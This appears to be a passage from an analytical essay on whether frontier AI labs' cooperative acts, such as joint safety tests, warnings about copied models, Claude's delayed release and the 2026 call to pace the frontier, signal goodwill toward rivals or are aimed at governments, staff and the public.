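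These tests gave each company much better evidence about its rival than a pledge could, because the company's own researchers ran them. The results could reduce distrust or increase it. Anthropic had reason to think better of OpenAI after testing o3, and worse after testing GPT-4.1. But the tests couldn't show what OpenAI would do with an unreleased model, or how much it would mind if Anthropic won.

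Each company gave up little. Apart from the relaxed filters, each gave its rival roughly the access any paying developer gets. Each also let a competitor publish unflattering findings, but they exchanged results beforehand. By the time they published, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on several of the problems Anthropic had found.

Outsiders had plenty of reasons to approve. OpenAI said one of its aims was to show "how labs can collaborate". Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called the exercise a rare moment of collaboration between rivals, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the results as useful to companies choosing a model. Suppose that 60% of low-enmity labs and 40% of high-enmity labs would agree to tests on these terms. After seeing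 a lab agree, an observer who had put the chance of low enmity at 30% should raise it to 39%.

Between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to 1 August and reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI said comparing models was standard industry practice. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, called the decision disappointing because OpenAI's models remained available to Anthropic.

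But Anthropic said OpenAI could keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The company seems to have separated cooperation that made both labs' models safer from cooperation that helped OpenAI compete. A lab with high enmity would do this, but a lab with low enmity might too, so that other customers would respect its terms. The two companies still published together 26 days later, which shows that their safety work could continue despite a commercial dispute, but not that either had stopped minding the other's success.

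In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Each would again test the other's commercially available models, and neither would keep the data it obtained. Rai (2026) cautions in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the deal was unfinished and its terms could change.

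Repeating the exercise after a year would be some evidence that the cooperation will last, and a contract would make it harder for either company to stop at will. The ban on keeping data suggests that each still worried about what the other might do with it. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, see unreleased models, while its reported talks with Anthropic concerned only models that customers could already buy. Letting a rival see an unreleased model would be a much larger sacrifice.

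Anthropic and OpenAI were openly hostile in the period between these two efforts. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Altman called the advertisements "clearly dishonest" and Anthropic an "authoritarian company", according to Transformer's *Going in blind*. The same week, the companies released new models within an hour of each other. Observers should discount a public quarrel for the same reason they should discount a public pledge. Advertisements are meant for customers, and a company may attack a competitor to win them over however much or little hostility there is between the two.

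*The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI could have shown goodwill more convincingly by turning down the work, but accepting it is only weak evidence of high enmity, because most companies would want the contract. If 90% of high-enmity labs and 70% of low-enmity labs would have taken it, the estimated probability of low enmity should fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

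### Warnings about copied models

American labs have reportedly shared information about attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models. A company can copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. A lab that spots such a campaign can warn a competitor about the accounts and patterns of questions to look for. The competitor is clearly the audience for this warning, because customers never see it, it is useful mainly to the competitor, and the competitor can check it against its own records.

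The sender's motive is less clear, because both labs lose customers to a cheap copy. As in the earlier example with three labs, a lab with high enmity towards a competitor may still help it against a third, and here the sender also improves its own position. Suppose a warning lowers the Chinese company's chance of winning the race by 1 percentage point and raises each American lab's chance by half a point. If the sender has an enmity of 1 towards both competitors, it gains 0.005, all from its own better chance of winning. If its enmity towards the other American lab is only 0.2, it gains a further 0.004 from that lab's better chance. In both cases, it will send the warning if it loses less than 0.005 by doing so.

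A lab with no enmity towards anybody would gain nothing in this example, because it would be equally happy if the Chinese company won. The warning is therefore evidence that the lab would mind a Chinese victory, but it is little evidence of how the lab would feel if its American rival won. A friendly lab could also give the warning because it feared that a copied model would be less safe, so the warning doesn't prove hostility towards China either.

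US officials may also reward such warnings. Chatham House says one of the US government's fears about regulating AI is losing the American lead over China. A lab might therefore want officials to hear about its private warnings, so when the press reports them, it is reasonable to ask who wanted them known.

How much a lab shares would reveal more than whether it shares. A lab gives up almost nothing by sharing a list of suspicious accounts, but fully describing how it detects copying is riskier, because a competitor could use the description to copy the lab's models without getting caught. Anthropic had reason to consider this risk after its 2025 dispute with OpenAI.

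### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report published in October 2023, treated this delay as a costly signal, and specifically as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it couldn't recover. The report argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, and that it wanted to encourage responsible habits in the industry.

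But hardly anyone could have seen the delay in 2022. To the public, a lab holding back a model looks the same as a lab without one. OpenAI may have heard rumours, but it couldn't have known how good Claude was or why Anthropic was waiting. Anthropic's staff and investors could have known more. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave them the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. If so, the most likely audience was people deciding whether to work for the company or fund it. Anthropic explained its decision publicly only in March 2023, when it was launching Claude and had something to gain from a reputation for restraint.

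The delay was a poor signal to OpenAI because an act that nobody sees can't influence a rival. It could still be good evidence of Anthropic's character once people learned of it, because the public couldn't reward the delay while it lasted and Anthropic risked letting a competitor launch first. A lab that cared most about not losing to OpenAI would have been less likely to take that risk.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic couldn't have known how successful ChatGPT would be, so it may have thought it was giving up much less than it did. It may also have delayed because the product needed work or because the company lacked the computing power to serve customers. Even if caution was the whole reason, Anthropic could have been wary of a race without being content to lose it. CSET also describes reducible costs, which a sender incurs up front but can recover later. If Anthropic's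 restraint later attracted customers and recruits who valued it, the delay would fit this description better, whatever the company intended.

The forum post argues that Anthropic abandoned its 2022 restraint with Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as being at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic did hold back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model and gave access only to selected partners. Because this decision was public, outsiders could reward it and competitors could learn how capable the model was. There is therefore more reason to be cautious about crediting Anthropic with restraint over Mythos than over its 2022 decision.

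CSET's report then led to a dispute about what regulators would infer from it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues that this was dangerous for the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the report as academic work about how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

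Toner and Altman disagreed partly about who was speaking and to whom. Toner was writing as a researcher for policymakers in general. Altman expected officials to read the report as an OpenAI director's judgment of her own company. Criticism from a director is more believable than the same words from an outside academic, because a director normally has reasons to protect the company. Altman may have been right about how officials would read the report, even if Toner didn't mean it that way. CSET had warned in its own summary that not all signals are intentional and that officials may misinterpret them without context.

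### The evidence about enmity

The table's last column covers only hostility between the labs. Some of these acts, most of all the joint tests, gave rivals better evidence about how careful a lab was.

| Act | Outside reward | What rivals could verify | What may be inferred about enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Goodwill of the government and the public | Very little, since the promises were general | Almost nothing |
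| Founding of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | A reputation for responsibility and influence over standards | Who belonged to it and what members chose to tell them | Almost nothing from membership |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Goodwill of several governments | Whether a lab had published a threshold, which it chose itself | Almost nothing |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Favour with officials who can delay launches and award contracts | Whether a lab met its deadlines, but not what its auditors found | Almost nothing, since labs with any enmity could sign and keep their speed |
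| Joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Praise in the press and reassurance for customers | How the other's public models behaved | Slight evidence of lower enmity, because the access cost little |
| Warnings about copied models | Possible favour with a government worried about China | Whether the accounts and patterns appeared in their own records | Little about the American rival, since both labs lose from copying |
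| Delayed release of Claude, 2022–23 | None from the public at the time, possibly some from staff and investors | Almost nothing until Anthropic explained it | Modest evidence of lower enmity in 2022, with several other explanations |

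## Was the 2026 call to "pace the frontier" addressed to rivals or to Washington?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of three competing labs backed him the same day. The labs compete on speed, so a joint slowdown would require a far greater sacrifice than a promise to test models or appoint auditors. Calling for one requires very little sacrifice, however, and the leaders' statements reached officials, employees, investors and the public as well as rival labs.

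### How the call developed

By late June, an institute within Anthropic had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing and building their own successors. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Daily Brief lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, so some of them had considerable influence over how fast their own companies moved.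 But according to the statement, competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, separately proposed that month that an American organisation test the most powerful models before release, with industry paying most of the cost. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three labs took up his idea of copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination.

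Amodei made that call in an essay on 12 September. Altman replied with his pledge to admit evaluators, and said that pacing had been a major topic within OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, whose lab is SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later qualified this, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support.

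On 14 September Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, recounts both statements because four consumers quoted them in a lawsuit on 18 September.

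Less than a week later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs would set up their standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the name is tentative and that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

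On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time with an outline for legislation.

### What the essay asks, and of whom

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and he was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

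| Subject | Asked of other labs | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | Act as if it had happened to them | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit them | Require every frontier company to match Anthropic |
| Coordination among democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Mediate or at least permit the talks |
| Global coordination | Nothing | Negotiate with authoritarian states |
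| Regulation | Help government make embedded evaluators permanent | Regulate all American frontier companies |

Other labs have something to do in four of these five rows, so the essay isn't addressed only to Washington. But Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). He also thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. Anthropic took the step about evaluators, the only one in the essay that it could take by itself.

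### The case for an offer to rivals

The antitrust waiver Amodei wanted suggests that the call was meant at least partly for rivals. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as one that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A lab that wanted only praise for its caution would have little reason to seek that permission. The labs had also been talking privately for weeks, and Altman said they would continue without legal protection.

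The essay also addressed rivals' concerns. Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competitor would need that assurance before agreeing to slow down. Making the offer in public could have made it more believable, because Anthropic's employees and customers also heard it, and some of them would think badly of the company if it then raced ahead. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, they would discipline what Anthropic told its rivals.

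But the essay made no specific offer that a rival could accept. Valassis told its competitor the price it wanted, and U-Haul named the discount it would tolerate. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the labs that supported Amodei named a model it would delay or said whether slowing down meant a week or six months. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

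The private talks also count against this reading of the essay. OpenAI and Google were already taking part, so Anthropic could have made any proposal to them there. By publishing the essay, Amodei reached people outside the talks. A few were other competitors, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, but most were officials, employees, customers and investors.

### The case for an appeal to government, staff and the public

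The July statement made only one request, to the US government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is largely a proposal for a law, which no competitor can enact. The essay lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the first two would require a company to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and would let the government block training as well as release.

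Labs also had to consider their worried staff. The week before the first essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, published a similar warning on 14 September. Labs therefore had good reason to show their remaining researchers that they shared the concern. Anthropic may also have wanted to reassure investors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, although he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

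A lab can also reach competitors through outsiders. In his second essay, Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

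If Anthropic's public commitments work this way, they are addressed to recruits in order to change what rivals do. They would work equally well on a hostile rival, since it too wants to hire the best researchers. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is what Amodei's account predicts, and OpenAI could make it without feeling any differently about Anthropic. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. A rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

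### The case for rules that bind others

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post on 13 September he wrote that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that companies begging for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

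Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a lab could profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose embedded evaluators cost each company 2 units. A large lab that admits them alone loses 2. If a law then requires them everywhere and drives out a smaller competitor that can't afford them, the large lab may gain 3 in extra business, leaving it 1 ahead. The article therefore attributes a commercial motive to Amodei's pairing of a voluntary commitment with a request that governments impose it on others. The American Conservative makes a similar argument about the cost of compliance, and says Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. Few start-ups could pay anything close to that, though a law needn't require them to spend so much.

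Amodei had already answered the general charge in a post from August, which The Code archives. He said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million size threshold. His preferred form of pacing would hold back only the very best models, which a cartel of leaders would be unlikely to want because it would help smaller companies catch up. Suppose Cohere is 12 months behind the leaders, and a law makes the leaders work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress while Cohere makes 12, so the gap shrinks to six months.

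His answer works less well for the standards authority, because the three companies would write the tests themselves and an exemption for small firms would depend on what they decided. Anthropic's record on bills doesn't settle the question either. It supported SB 53, was ambivalent about the earlier SB 1047, and now opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

Gomez's reading and the appeal-to-government reading both make Washington the audience, because in each the call is worthwhile mainly for the response it gets from Washington. They differ over who would bear the burden. Readers can therefore accept that Amodei was writing for officials without deciding whether Gomez is right about him.

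### Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* read the same statements as a deal between competitors. The four plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the four want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, who would get less for their money if AI improved more slowly. They are seeking triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

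In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance, and OpenAI's later statements as confirmation. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the labs' request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

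The plaintiffs don't claim that the four labs' fears are fake. They argue that the labs could have broken the law even if those fears are sincere, because competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

They need to show acceptance because section 1, unlike the law the FTC used against U-Haul, requires an agreement. The complaint looks weakest on this point. Altman accepted evaluators, who don't slow anything by themselves, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man endorsed Amodei's full plan. The public statements also don't specify a speed, as an agreement to slow down normally would.

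The complaint has no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, whereas in the airline case the government could quote employees who described what the ticket dates were for. The four companies had not responded to CBS News' request for comment by the day after the filing. Their obvious defence is that they were asking the government to act, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects, but the doctrine wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down in the meantime. Altman's remark about not waiting for legislation makes that defence harder to argue.

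The lawsuit provides no new evidence about whom the labs were addressing, since the plaintiffs built it from statements that were already public. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they might find a memo about the essay's intended audience, or notes from the talks on the standards body.

### The waiver and the carve-out in Congress

Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them. The government would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations but wouldn't have to take part in them. The plaintiffs say that no such waiver exists and that Congress has passed no exemption.

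Congress was considering a more limited proposal in July. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff, who are from opposite parties, that would let labs share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. This would help a lab warn competitors about somebody copying its models or attacking its systems. It wouldn't obviously help two labs agree on when to train the next model, which is why Amodei's request is more contentious. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

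Asking for a waiver is weak evidence that a lab wants to coordinate, because asking requires little of the lab and the government may well refuse. A lab can win credit for saying it would slow down with the others if the law allowed it, while being quite sure it will never have to.

Observers would learn more if the waiver were *granted*. For now, a lab that doesn't offer its rivals a mutual pause may be following legal advice, even if it is willing to cooperate. If the labs got permission to discuss limits and then proposed none, they could no longer cite the law, which is now their best excuse.

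### The seven tests

The essay and the private talks give different results on several of the tests, so it helps to keep them apart.

**Channel.** Anyone could read the essay. The talks took place among three competitors, and the public learned of them from anonymous sources and then from OpenAI itself.

Amodei's essay opens with his hopes for medicine and his father's death from a disease that later became curable. A competitor doesn't need to hear this, but could use Anthropic's training schedule, which Amodei didn't give. The talks covered tests, accident reports and auditors, all of which a rival could use.

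Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. A rival could rely on the evaluators' findings if the evaluators saw enough, but thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them fully employee-like access, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Labs protect intellectual property chiefly from competitors, so the rivalry that pacing is supposed to restrain also makes pacing harder to verify.

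In September the labs sacrificed almost no speed. Anthropic had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, but that was before the essay, and it had also just released new models. The sacrifice was more substantial with the second essay, when Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment.

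Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how much this delay might hurt a lab's chances. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a six-week head start multiplies them by about 1.11. If a lab with an even chance against one rival delays by six weeks and never makes up the time, its chance of winning falls to about 47%. Under Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs, this lowers the lab's expected payoff by about 0.026 if its enmity is 1, and by about 0.007 if its enmity is 0.25. The delay is therefore some evidence of lower enmity, provided that Anthropic didn't need the six weeks anyway and that outsiders didn't compensate it for the delay.

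Anthropic's commitment on evaluators was unilateral, so it didn't depend on what OpenAI did next. Amodei attributed the six-week delay to the model's needs and didn't mention any competitor's schedule. Both facts suggest that rivals weren't the intended audience, though an unconditional signal can still be meant for a rival, as Haig's briefing of Zhou certainly was.

The labs continued with their standards body after the White House order stalled and after the lawsuit, so something other than the administration's goodwill was sustaining the project. It could have been the rivals' response, or the hope of heading off a stricter law later.

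Timing is a nearly useless test here because anyone can find an event that fits their preferred explanation. Within a few weeks of the first essay there were reports on the Hugging Face attack, a resignation from Anthropic, a new OpenAI model and preparations for a share sale.

On balance, the essay was aimed mainly at outsiders, and the talks on standards were mainly between rivals. But the talks are only modest evidence about whether the rivals are hostile to each other, since hostile competitors would also want a say in the standards.

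### A hostile president and other audiences

Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Cooperation is stronger evidence of goodwill when its audience punishes it than when its audience rewards it, so Trump's hostility might seem to make the labs' call more credible.

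The earlier example of the joint pledge shows when a signature would be informative. In that example, a high-enmity lab signed only if it gained more than 3 from outsiders. Suppose a lab that signs gains 2 from staff, 1.5 from customers and the public, and 2 from the administration. The total is 5.5, so the high-enmity lab signs. If the administration instead takes away 1 and the risk of a lawsuit takes away another 0.5, the total falls to 2. The high-enmity lab then refuses, and a signature is informative again.

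But other officials may reward a lab for signing even if the president won't. Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) points out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. If a lab expects their goodwill to be worth 1.5, the total returns to 3.5 and the high-enmity lab signs. Amodei published his outline for legislation after the election that gave Democrats control. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union had also called for international oversight of frontier AI. Altman was still appealing to the president too, and answered Trump's refusal by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

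The example also assumes that a lab loses 4 by making the pledge. It might lose only 0.5 by publishing an essay, or a short post agreeing with one. A high-enmity lab that valued better relations at 1 would then join in even if outside rewards and penalties cancelled out. The president's disapproval would reveal much more about a lab that was giving up months of progress than about one only calling for restraint.

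Legal exposure probably matters less than it seems to. Suppose ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. If a company had a 5% chance of losing the case and had to pay the full amount, its expected loss would be $18 million, less than a tenth of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost. A court order against further talks could matter more. Any lab that coordinates with competitors also takes on this legal risk, so taking it doesn't show whether the lab is seeking safety or profit.

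Legal exposure does explain the essay's vagueness, because a lawyer who reads a draft will cross out the date on which the company proposes to stop training. The missing terms are still a reason to doubt that the essay was an offer, but a weaker one than if the labs had been free to state them.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Labs that sincerely wanted to slow down together also couldn't see how capable each other's unreleased models were. Suppose two labs agree to hold back for a year, and each gains 5 if both do. A lab that secretly carries on gains 8, unless the other notices in time and resumes, in which case neither gains anything. If the chance of being noticed is *q*, cheating is worth 8(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 5 whenever *q* is below 3/8. If the labs had only release dates to go by, *q* might be 0.1, and cheating would be worth 7.2. If inspectors raised *q*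 to 0.5, cheating would be worth 4, and both labs would keep the agreement.

Musk's version of pacing would make this harder. If companies continue their research but withhold the results from the public, the gap between each lab's best model and what its competitors can observe grows.

Hidden models can also cause an agreement to collapse even if every lab is keeping it. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and the rival then releases a surprisingly strong model. A cheating rival would do this with probability 0.6. An honest rival would do it with probability 0.15, because it might have finished the model before the agreement began. The estimated chance of cheating rises to 31%. The rival is still probably honest, but a nervous lab may leave the agreement rather than wait to find out.

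A lab could prevent such misunderstandings by showing its rival what it already has. But if this revealed a large lead, the rival might refuse to slow down at all, because it would be agreeing to stay in second place. A lab that was behind might worry that its investors would find out. So both labs have a reason to hide their models, even if they aren't hostile to each other.

### Conduct that would separate the readings

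What the labs do next could tell observers more than another essay.

| Conduct | If the call was an offer to rivals | If it was an appeal to outsiders | If it was meant to bind others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs quietly inspect each other's training plans | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A lab delays a model when its rival does, and resumes when the rival resumes | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
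| A lab announces a delay just before a hearing or share sale, whatever its rivals do | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| The labs get a waiver and then propose no limits | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| The labs press for a law that exempts smaller companies | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| The standards authority gives companies like Cohere an equal vote | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |

Reciprocal inspection would be the strongest evidence that labs were addressing their rivals, because each lab would be giving a competitor something it could exploit. Embedding evaluators is much weaker evidence, because they report on one company at a time and a lab can admit them to satisfy the public without caring whether a rival believes their findings.

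Matched delays would be easier for outsiders to see. Anthropic's six-week delay could be the start of a series of them if OpenAI held back a model for a similar time and both companies extended or ended their delays together. A single match wouldn't prove much, since the same kind of accident could frighten both labs, or both could be short of chips. Several matches would be harder to explain this way. Even then, the labs might be coordinating because the race had become too expensive, so an observer would also want to know whether they spent the time on safety.
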